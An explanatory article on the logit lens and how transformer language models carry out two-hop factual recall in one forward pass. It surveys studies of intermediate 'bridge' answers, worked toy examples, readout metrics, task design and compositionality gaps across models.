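# The logit lens and two-hop recall: reading a language model's intermediate answers

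## How a transformer carries information while it answers a two-hop question

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer, and the first fact supplies the subject of the second. To complete the sentence "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a person would typically think of France and then of its capital, Paris. Large language models often complete such sentences correctly too, without writing "France" anywhere. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, can investigate whether "France" appears inside the model before it produces "Paris". A common tool for this is the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate internal state as if it were the final output. This section follows the Eiffel Tower sentence through a model to show what there is to decode.

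### From tokens to an answer

The transformer is the standard architecture for building large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, an early model still used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

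The first step is the embedding, in which the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the sentence. At this stage the vector at "Tower" depends only on the token "Tower" and contains no information about the "Eiffel" before it or about France.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, around 30 in a small model and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each sublayer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. In the notation that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) use in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

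$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention sublayer and $m_i^{\ell}$ that of the MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and writes to it. What one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. And because the vector has anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, it can hold a good many things side by side.

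Attention moves information between positions, and no other part of the transformer does. Each attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head at position $i$ gives a weight $A_{ij}$ to its own position and to every earlier position $j$, with the weights summing to one, and then adds

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

to the residual stream at $i$. The weights determine where the head reads from. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which stay the same for every input once training has ended, determine what it copies. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, a head at "Tower" can fetch "Eiffel" from just before it, after which the vector at "Tower" can represent the monument and not merely some tower.

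The MLP works on one position at a time. Roughly, it compares the vector there with a large set of learned patterns and adds an associated vector to the stream for each pattern that matches, which is why interpretability researchers often treat MLPs as a kind of database. Once the vector at "Tower" represents the monument, the MLPs can add what the model has learned about it, such as its associations with Paris, France, iron and tourists. Much of this may be useless. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model already recalls basketball and Chicago at the token "Jordan", before it reaches "plays the sport of".

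The last step is the unembedding. The model takes the final vector at the last position, here the word "is", normalises it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and "Paris" gets the highest one if the earlier steps have worked. Only the vector at "is" is used in this calculation, so whatever the model recalled at "Tower" can affect the next word only if attention carries it to "is".

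A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so word order limits where each step can happen. In the example sentence, "capital" and "country" come before "Eiffel Tower", so the vector at "Tower" can already take them into account, and "France" or even "Paris" could form there. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in a country whose capital is", both words come after "Tower", so the vector there can't use them. The model could still recall France at "Tower", as one of many facts about the monument, but it can use the request for a capital only at later positions. A researcher who looks for "France" only at the last position may therefore miss it.

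### One forward pass, two possible routes

All of this happens in a single forward pass: the vectors go up through the layers once, and one token comes out. The central study of the subject, by Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asks how "feedforward" language models solve two-hop tasks, and it uses the word in this sense. (Confusingly, many papers also call the MLP the feed-forward layer. The two uses have nothing to do with each other.)

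The restriction to one pass matters because a model that can write before it answers can output "The Eiffel Tower is in France" and use that text as input to later passes, which makes the intermediate step visible. In a single pass, the model writes no intermediate text, so any representation of "France" exists only in the activations, the numbers that the network computes for this input.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues from first principles that a model's intermediate answer should be in the residual stream. The natural way to work out (3 + 4) × 2 is to compute seven first, a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Information passes between layers only through the residual stream, so if one layer computes the seven and a later one doubles it, the seven has to pass through the stream in some form. This argument shows where to look for an intermediate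 answer if the model computes one, but not whether the model does so or whether a given decoder can read the form it takes.

Khandelwal and Pavlick write a two-hop task as

$$y = g(f(x))$$

Two-hop recall means producing $y = g(f(x))$ from $x$ in one forward pass, where $f$ and $g$ are facts or functions that the model knows. In the running example, $x$ is the Eiffel Tower, $f$ maps a landmark to its country, $g$ maps a country to its capital, and $y$ is Paris. The value $f(x)$, here France, is the intermediate answer, which many papers call the bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also uses this term and extends it to chains of any length, in which each fact $r_i$ maps one entity to the next, $e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i)$, and every entity between the first and the last is a bridge. Besides facts about the world, Khandelwal and Pavlick use arithmetic, translation and string reversal as functions.

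The model can get from $x$ to $y$ in two ways. On the compositional route, it computes $f(x)$ first and then applies $g$ to the result. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks asks for the antonym of an English word in Spanish (*bogus*, *authentic*, *auténtico*). In Llama 3 3B, a small open model from Meta, they could decode the English antonym in the middle layers before the Spanish word appeared. On the direct route, which they also call idiomatic, the model maps $x$ straight to $g(f(x))$. When asked for the birth year of a film's director (*Cape Fear*, Martin Scorsese, 1942), the same model produced correct years with no decodable signal of the director. The evidence for the direct route is weaker because it rests on not finding a signal.

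A model can take a direct route from $x$ to $y$ if the training text pairs them often enough for it to learn the pair as a separate fact. This makes the Eiffel Tower sentence a bad test, because the tower is in Paris and a model that knows only its city will give the right answer without using France.

A model can use both routes at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin.

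### How a model recalls a single fact

Each hop on its own is a case of one-hop recall, which researchers have studied for longer and in more detail. The older account comes largely from Geva and colleagues, who tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45% in earlier layers.

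They derived a sequence of three steps from this and further experiments. Early MLPs first enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject. Information about the relation then moves to the last position, where attention heads extract the attribute that matches the relation. Decoding the subject's vector into words makes the enrichment easy to see. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers in GPT-2, the share of such related words fell by about 88%. Switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. The evidence for extraction is less consistent, since the output of at least one attention sublayer had the final answer as its top token in only 68% of the GPT-2 prompts.

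Later work has complicated this account, though *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) still describes a version of it as canonical. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) identified heads that read the relation and largely ignore the subject. For a question about a capital, such a head would raise the scores of capitals in general. The right answer scores highest because several partial contributions like this one add up in its favour. These heads also explain why wrong answers of the right type appear among the top outputs.

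Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers a model needs to recall a fact. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's vector through a chosen subset of layers and gave the skipped layers the corresponding vectors for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. The smallest sufficient set had about six members on average in Llama 3.1 8B, counting the embedding, and about eight in Qwen3 8B. In Llama, 33% of these sets had a gap of at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen. For roughly four facts in five, the researchers also found a second sufficient set that was longer and deeper in the network. They caution that the model may never use these second sets in an ordinary run, without intervention. Even so, the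 results make it hard to say that a fact is stored in a single layer.

The other study, *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026), concerns timing. Agarwal took the vector at the last position of one prompt and used it to replace the corresponding vector in another. Moving it from a prompt about the language of France into one about the capital of France made the model answer "French" from the early or middle layers on. Moving it from a prompt about the capital of Japan produced "Tokyo" reliably only 10 to 16 layers later. This suggests that the last position contains information about the relation, such as language or capital, well before it contains information about the country. Information about the country is already available at the country's own token in the early layers. Swapping the vector there succeeded 90 to 100% of the time, while the same swap at the last position almost always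 failed in those layers. The four models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and the prompts are simple blanks to fill, but the order was the same in every model.

These timings suggest that two-hop recall could leave few layers for the second lookup. Layers run in a fixed order, so a lookup that needs "France" as its input can only happen above the layer where "France" forms. In Llama 3 8B, the entity became dominant at the last position at about layer 20 of 32. If the second lookup could start only then, at that position, it would have about 12 layers left. But "France" could form much earlier at "Tower", and the second lookup could begin there. Agarwal did not test two-hop prompts.

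### Why the route matters

Interest in two-hop recall comes partly from an old dispute in philosophy and cognitive science. People can combine familiar parts into new wholes, and some theorists, notably Jerry Fodor, have held that the mind must therefore work like a formal language, with symbols and rules for combining them. Critics reply that people depart from logic so often that the mind must work some other way. Khandelwal and Pavlick argue that language models bear on this dispute because their behaviour looks compositional while their architecture has no explicit symbolic machinery. A model that answers two-hop questions correctly by the direct route would behave compositionally without processing information compositionally, at least on those questions. It would probably do worse on related questions, because a single mapping from landmark to capital contains nothing it could reuse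 to find the country's currency. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional route to generalise better for this sort of reason, though they did not test it.

The other reason is practical, since much of the hope for supervising AI systems rests on reading the reasoning they write out before they act. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) points out that this works only to the extent that models need to write their reasoning down. To test whether they do, the study fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that combined two facts, with no written steps allowed. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was already known from ordinary training. No text had paired these questions with their answers, so the models could not have memorised the answers and must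 have combined the two facts internally. A supervisor who read only the output of such a model would see the answer but not the intermediate step.

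## How to compute and read the logit lens

When a model answers a two-hop question in a single forward pass, any intermediate answer exists only as numbers in the residual stream. The logit lens translates these numbers into words. It takes the residual-stream vector $h$ at some layer and position and treats it as if it were the model's final vector:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Both are already part of the model, so the lens needs no training of its own. The computation has four steps:

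1. Run the model on the prompt and save $h$ at the chosen layer and position.
2. Apply the final normalisation, which brings $h$ to the scale that the unembedding matrix normally receives.
3. Multiply the result by $W_U$. Each token's logit is the dot product of the vector with that token's row, so a token scores high when the vector points in the direction of its row.
4. Rank the tokens by logit. The softmax doesn't change their order.

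In the largest version of GPT-2, $h$ has 1,600 dimensions and the ranking covers 50,257 tokens. Researchers typically repeat the steps at every layer and position, then show the results as a grid with the top token and one number in each cell. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser version of this grid for people with no background in machine learning.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula from the model's own computation. If $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream, a model with $L$ layers computes its output logits as

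$$W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)$$

Setting the sum to zero gives the logit lens. The top token in a readout is therefore the one that would come out if the remaining layers added nothing. (Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, which is one reason why Belrose and colleagues went on to build a successor.)

This derivation assumes that each layer only adds to the stream, as in most leading models. In an older design, each layer also normalises the stream after adding to it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the lens to a chess-playing network with this design by removing what the later layers add while keeping their normalisations.

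### A toy example

Suppose that a model has only three dimensions and three tokens, and leave out normalisation. The unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "tower", (0, 1, 0) for "France" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "Paris". The model has three layers, and the lens gives these logits after each of them:

| State | tower | France | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1: (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| After layer 2: (1, 2, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
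| After layer 3: (0.5, 1, 3) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

"France" leads only in the middle. The model's output is "Paris", and nothing in that output reveals that "France" was ever ahead.

After layer 2, "Paris" scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6, and 1.2 of that comes from the second component of the state, which represents France. The rows for "France" and "Paris" overlap, so increasing that component raises both scores. If the third component were zero, "Paris" would still score 1.2 and beat "tower".

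The overlap also works in the other direction, which is more of a problem for research on two-hop recall. A state that points exactly along the "Paris" row, (0, 0.6, 0.8), gives "France" a score of 0.6 and "tower" a score of zero. "France" ranks second even though no layer has computed it as a separate step. Intermediate and final answers are usually related in meaning, so researchers should expect some of this effect in real models.

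*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies such overlaps in real unembedding matrices. It breaks each row into a small number of features that many rows share, then calculates how much each feature contributes to a token's score. In Qwen3.5 2B, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the lens puts "bug" about 20 logits above "insect", and the features that contribute most to the gap concern software defects. The logit alone could not have shown this, because "bug" has a single row for all its senses. The breakdown is approximate. For 78% of the logit differences the researchers tested in this model, it got the sign right and the size to within half. Even so, eight features per sense were enough to identify which sense of a word a text was using with about 90% accuracy across 20 ambiguous words, compared with 41% when the researchers shuffled the labels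 used to choose the features.

The interpretation of a readout also depends on its position. A transformer predicts a next token at every position, although only the prediction at the last one continues the text. In "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a lens readout at "is" can be read as a provisional answer, but a readout at "Tower" can't, because the next word there is "stands". A high rank for "France" at "Tower" more likely reflects recalled facts about the monument. Lincroft and colleagues give an example from a real model, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third at "Tower" after layer 20. Their prompt asked about the city where the tower stands, which takes only one hop, so "France" can rank first at "Tower" even when the question doesn't require it as an intermediate step.

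### Probability, rank and reciprocal rank

To follow a token through the layers, a researcher needs one number per readout. The toy example gives these values for three common choices:

| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: probability | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| France: rank | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| France: reciprocal rank | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Paris: probability | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
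| Paris: rank | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Paris: reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |

A token's probability, unlike its rank, reflects how far its logit is above or below the others. "France" has the same rank after layers 1 and 3, but its probability is twice as high after layer 1. However, probability also depends on the overall scale of the logits. Doubling every number in the layer 2 state would raise the probability of "France" from 0.49 to 0.63 without changing the order of the tokens. This makes probabilities hard to compare between layers whose distributions differ in sharpness. In middle layers, the top token may have a low probability simply because the distribution is spread over thousands of tokens.

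Rank avoids the problem of scale, but average rank can be misleading. If a token comes first in one example and 20,000th in another, its average rank is about 10,000, which describes neither. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank, so first place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and 20,000th as almost 0. The average for the same two examples is about 0.5. A token that came second both times would also average 0.5, so researchers have to look at the individual examples to tell these cases apart.

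Reciprocal rank also drops quickly as a token moves down the ranking. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token at rank 100 is in the top 0.2%, which would be very unlikely for a word unrelated to the computation, yet its reciprocal rank is only 0.01. A value near zero therefore means that the token was not among the top few, but the lens may still show clear evidence of it.

All three measures apply to single tokens, but many names take several. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore represent each answer by its first token.

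### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist named the logit lens and described it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. The post applies the lens to the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 as it predicts, word by word, a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. A commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, another language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

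The earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After the text "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers decoded to "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", they decoded first to "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor", and then to the correct "oregressive". The guesses didn't always improve. After "175", intermediate layers decoded to "million" and the final output was a comma, but the actual next word was "billion". In most cases, though, the model's final top guess already ranked near the top by the middle layers.

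A word that leads in the middle of such a sequence may be a guess that later layers dropped rather than a step toward the final answer. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which a philosophy student gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably for "copilot". "Steward" is not a plausible step toward "copilot". Similarly, "France" at the last position could be the result of a first lookup or a poor early guess at the capital.

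nostalgebraist was more surprised by what happened to the input. The vector at each position starts out as the embedding of the current token, and one might expect it to change gradually into a prediction of the next. Instead, the readouts almost never looked like the input, even after the first layer. An addendum to the post qualifies this. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,000, and rare words kept more of their standing than common ones.

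Information can be available to a model without appearing in the readout. In one of the post's examples, the prompt says what people sometimes mean by the word "plasma", then begins a second sentence about what they mean at other times and stops just before the word would appear again. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", and it could attend to the earlier occurrence, but at the last position the word becomes the top prediction only in the final layers. The post therefore describes the lens as giving a partial view of the model's internals.

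### Why intermediate states are readable at all

The lens is not mathematically guaranteed to work. nostalgebraist gives the example of a model that rotates its vectors at every layer and undoes the rotations later. Its outputs would be identical to GPT-2's, but the unembedding matrix would turn its intermediate vectors into gibberish.

The post offers two reasons why real models don't do this. First, layers add to a shared vector, so anything a layer doesn't change stays in the same coordinates. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over a single large one. As a rough illustration, one change of size 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, while two changes of size 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Both reasons are plausible, but the post doesn't test them. They also apply better to predictions than to intermediate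 answers. Writing "Paris" in the output's coordinates directly helps the model give the right answer, but writing "France" in them raises the score of a wrong answer, which later layers then have to overcome.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, provide more direct evidence, at least for MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the vectors associated with its learned patterns:

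$$o = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The weight $m_i$ depends on the input, but the vector $v_i$ is fixed, so multiplying $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes whenever it is active. The researchers did this for 120 randomly chosen vectors from a 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from another model, WikiLM. They asked graduate students to look for common themes among the top 30 tokens of each vector. One vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". The students could assign 37% of the top tokens to a theme in GPT-2 and 55% in WikiLM, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors with similar statistics.

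The readability largely disappeared when the researchers decoded an MLP's whole output instead of its separate parts. The students could then assign only 12% of the tokens in GPT-2 and 20% in WikiLM to a theme, excluding themes that consisted of punctuation and very common words. So the combined output that a layer adds on a given input may not be readable, even though its parts often are.

An intervention suggests that the themes annotators saw reflect how the vectors affect the model's output. The researchers picked ten vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their weights at a high value. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while GPT-2 became modestly worse at predicting ordinary text.

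They also examined how a word loses first place in the ranking. In the toy example, layer 3 directly lowers the score of "France". In the real models, the MLP vectors that contributed most gave the displaced word an average score close to zero, while they strongly promoted the words that reached the top and stayed there. Words therefore seem to lose first place mostly because others overtake them. If this holds for intermediate answers, they should fall gradually in the ranking after the model has used them, so the lens can detect them at several layers.

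### The whole stream or a single layer's contribution

A lens readout combines the outputs of all layers so far, so it can't show what each one contributed. To see one component's contribution, researchers multiply its output by the unembedding matrix, as in the study of MLP vectors. They call this direct logit attribution when they use it to explain the final logits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as the way to isolate a single layer or attention head.

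The toy example shows how the lens reading can differ from a layer's contribution. Layer 2 changed the state from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0.5), so it added (−1, 1, 0.5). This contributes −1 to "tower", +1 to "France" and +1 to "Paris". The lens shows "France" in the lead after layer 2, but the layer raised "France" and "Paris" equally, so "France" leads "Paris" only because it was already ahead. Layer 3 added (−0.5, −1, 2.5), which contributes −0.5 to "tower", −1 to "France" and +1.4 to "Paris".

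These contributions add up exactly to the change in each logit only if normalisation is left out, because normalisation rescales the whole vector and makes the effect of each part depend on all the others. Many researchers leave it out, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does. Contributions don't add up in probabilities either, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out. In the toy example, layer 2 adds one logit each to "France" and "Paris", but the probability of "France" rises by 26 percentage points and that of "Paris" by 18.

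A more serious limitation is that attribution counts only a component's direct path to the output. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that many components act mainly through later ones. If an attention head transforms an MLP's output, that output has to go through the head's matrices before the unembedding gives a meaningful result. Unembedding it directly shows a side effect, which may look plausible but be misleading. On the compositional route, the layer that writes "France" contributes to "Paris" by supplying the input for a later lookup, and direct attribution to "Paris" would miss that contribution. In the toy example, it would also credit the layer for the wrong reason, because a vector along the "France" row raises "Paris" by 0.6 through the overlap alone.

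### The argument surfaces before the answer

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the lens to track how models answer one-hop questions. In their main example, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, names the capital of Poland after one solved question about Somalia. At the last position, the first 12 layers (0 to 11) decoded to nonsense. The top token was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. "Poland" is the argument $x$ of a function that maps countries to capitals, and "Warsaw" is its value $f(x)$.

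In a plot of reciprocal rank by layer, the argument's curve rises and then falls, while the answer's curve rises and crosses it, forming an X. Merullo and colleagues found this pattern in most of the models they tested, from GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, and on three tasks: naming capitals, capitalising words and putting verbs into the past tense. The pattern was clearer in larger models, and the curves usually crossed about two thirds of the way through the layers.

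They traced the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" to the MLP in layer 19 and tested whether its output would have the same effect in another context. They gave the model a repeating string of unrelated words, "table mug free China", which contained no hint of capitals, and replaced the outputs of several late MLPs with the vector saved from layer 19. "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all countries, the correct capital moved on average from about 10th place to about 3rd and came first in 21% of cases. In about 37% of cases the intervention had no real effect, perhaps because GPT-2 Medium hasn't learned the less prominent capitals well. The vector therefore seems to represent something like "go from the country to its capital", but not reliably enough to explain the whole process.

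When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the X disappeared. "Warsaw" led from layer 16, and "Poland" never reached the top. The model could copy the answer from the prompt without having to recall it. Both prompts mention Poland and end with the same question, so this difference makes the X more convincing as a sign of recall.

It is less clear how widely the mechanism applies. Merullo and colleagues found it only for one-to-one relations, such as country and capital, and not for many-to-one relations, such as country and official language. Many hops in two-hop questions are many-to-one. For example, many landmarks stand in France, and many directors were born in 1942. Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave a different account in 2023, in which attention heads extract the answer from the subject's position. Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear how and when the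 two mechanisms interact.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the X as a template and looked for a third curve, for the intermediate answer, between the other two. Finding an intermediate answer would tell us more than finding "Poland", because the model could copy "Poland" from the prompt but has to produce an intermediate answer itself. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, shows one case in Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. With the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the top candidates in the lower layers were words like "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared among them after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29.

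## How to choose questions and examples

Seeing "spider" before "eight" in the logit lens is evidence for the compositional route only if the model used "spider" to get to "eight". The choice of questions largely determines whether a researcher can conclude this. The model might have memorised the answer to a question or lack one of the two facts needed, and the intermediate and final answers might start with the same token. The central study by Khandelwal and Pavlick is a useful guide to these problems because it covers 18 tasks and explains many of its choices.

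### The tasks

| Steps | Example | Size | Used with the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| word → antonym → Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico | 2,398 | yes |
| word → antonym → German | philosophical → practical → praktisch | 2,398 | yes |
| word → antonym → French | excessive → insufficient → insuffisant | 2,398 | yes |
| book → author → birth year | The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas → John Boyne → 1971 | 2,228 | yes |
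| song → artist → birth year | Heartbreak Hotel → Elvis Presley → 1935 | 958 | no |
| film → director → birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 | 2,180 | yes |
| landmark → country → capital | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad | 1,385 | yes |
| park → country → capital | Mount Rainier National Park → United States → Washington, D.C. | 743 | yes |
| person → university → founding year | Andi Gutmans → Technion → 1924 | 4,992 | no |
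| person → university → founder | Ezra Abbot → Bowdoin College → James Bowdoin | 4,996 | no |
| product → company → chief executive | NES-101 → Nintendo → Shuntaro Furukawa | 1,904 | yes |
| product → company → headquarters | Toyota Alphard → Toyota → Toyota | 2,276 | yes |
| number → plus 10 → doubled | 699 → 709 → 1418 | 1,000 | yes |
| number → plus 100 → doubled | 922 → 1022 → 2044 | 1,000 | yes |
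| number → remainder after dividing by 20 → doubled | 891 → 11 → 22 | 1,000 | no |
| number in words → digits → doubled | one hundred and forty-eight → 148 → 296 | 1,000 | yes |
| word → last letter removed → reversed | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser | 2,946 | no |
| colour code → hue rotated by 120° → colour name | 8a735a → 598a73 → dimgray | 1,000 | no |

Khandelwal and Pavlick chose functions that a model could have learned in ordinary training, with words, names or numbers as inputs and outputs. They took the factual tasks from Wikidata and IMDb and kept only well-known subjects, judged by measures such as a film's number of votes on IMDb, because a model is more likely to have learned facts about these. They also required each subject to have a single answer. A film with two directors has two possible intermediate answers, and a researcher looking for one could miss the other.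 Finally, they left out parks and landmarks in their country's capital, such as the Eiffel Tower, because these make bad tests.

Half of the tasks have a second possible intermediate answer, because the model can also apply the functions in another order. To get from 922 to 2044, it can add 100 to get 1022 and then double that, or double 922 to get 1844 and then add 200. If the researchers looked only for 1022, they would mistake the second method for the direct route, so they look for both numbers. Most of the factual tasks don't have this problem, because a film, for example, has no birth year to look up first.

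### Prompts that don't name the steps

Each prompt has ten randomly chosen solved examples followed by the new input. The examples give only the input and the final answer, such as *bogus* and *auténtico*, and the model has to work out the task from them. A single example would often be ambiguous. If Taq-i Kisra is paired with Baghdad, the task could be to name the capital of the landmark's country or the nearest large city. Ten examples from different countries make it much more likely that the task is to name the capital.

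Other researchers have used prompts that spell out the steps. For example, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually avoid this wording because it could push the model towards the compositional route. The phrase "the singer of" is close to an instruction to identify the singer first. If "Stevie" then appeared in a lens readout, it would show only that the model can take this route when the wording suggests it.

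Leaving the steps out makes failures harder to interpret. A model might know who directed a film and when that person was born, yet fail to infer from ten titles and years that the task is about directors. That would look the same as failing to combine the two facts.

The examples also have to differ from the question, so Khandelwal and Pavlick don't allow the two to share an input, intermediate answer or final answer. Otherwise the prompt for a park in Chile might already contain "Santiago", and the model could copy the answer without recalling it. This can change the readout completely, as it did with the Warsaw prompts.

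A space at the end of the prompt affects the readout. The Llama tokenizer treats a word and the space before it as one token, but it separates a number from the space before it. If the prompt for a birth year ended without a space, the model's next token would be the space, and the readout at the last position would not be a provisional answer. The researchers therefore include the space when the answer is a number and omit it when the answer is a word. They also tried several prompt templates and found no significant difference in performance.

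### Testing each hop on its own

A wrong answer to a two-hop question says little about composition if the model never knew one of the facts. Researchers therefore test each hop separately and calculate the compositionality gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with all hops right but the composition wrong}}{\text{questions with all hops right}}$$

Suppose a model recalls both facts for 50 combined questions but answers only 30 of them correctly. Its gap is 20/50, or 40%. In tasks that allow a second order, Khandelwal and Pavlick also require the model to get the hops right in that order.

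Press and colleagues documented the gap in 2022 with the GPT-3 family, using questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that it persists in later models. For Llama 3 3B, it ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks, so on some tasks the model failed the composition every time it solved all the hops. How often the model solved all the hops in a task did not correlate with how often it could then solve the composition ($r^2 = 0.00$).

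They compared other models on four tasks with 100 examples each: antonym to Spanish, add 100 then double, park to capital, and book to author's birth year.

| Models compared | Released | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 405B parameters | 2024 | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B parameters | late 2024 to spring 2025 | 74% to 49% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | May 2024 and April 2025 | 49% and 18% |
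| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | 41% and 31% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size. There was no improvement from Llama 3 70B to the 405B version that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

The last two rows compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model, which can write before it answers (here up to 2,000 tokens). The DeepSeek comparison is probably fairer, because R1 came out a month after V3 and builds on the same base model. OpenAI's o4-mini came out 11 months after GPT-4o, and the company has disclosed little about how the two differ. The reasoning models' scores don't measure two-hop recall in a single forward pass, because these models can write down the intermediate answer. They still had gaps of 18% and 31%, which suggests that some of the failures have another cause, such as not working out the task from the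 examples.

Another experiment supports this. The researchers put an instruction before the examples, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." They left out the OpenAI models and the instruction-tuned Llama because their answers became harder to score. A clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Part of the original gap in larger models therefore seems to reflect the prompt format. The figures in the table are best read as the gap for the original prompt format, not as a general measure of how well a model combines facts.

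Models can also answer each hop but miss the combined question on test sets that state the steps. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of facts. The models correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions for each hop, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first phrasing. They often gave the intermediate answer instead, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, and seem to have stopped after the first hop. Gemma 3 1B answered 11 combined questions correctly in each of two phrasings, but it got both phrasings and both hops right for only nine chains. A researcher who uses only one phrasing may therefore include questions that the model can't answer reliably.

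### Why a model can know both facts and fail to combine them

The persistent gap may come mainly from the second hop. Yang and colleagues found that larger models recalled the intermediate answer more strongly but didn't get better at using it. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also cites earlier research as evidence that the second hop is the bottleneck.

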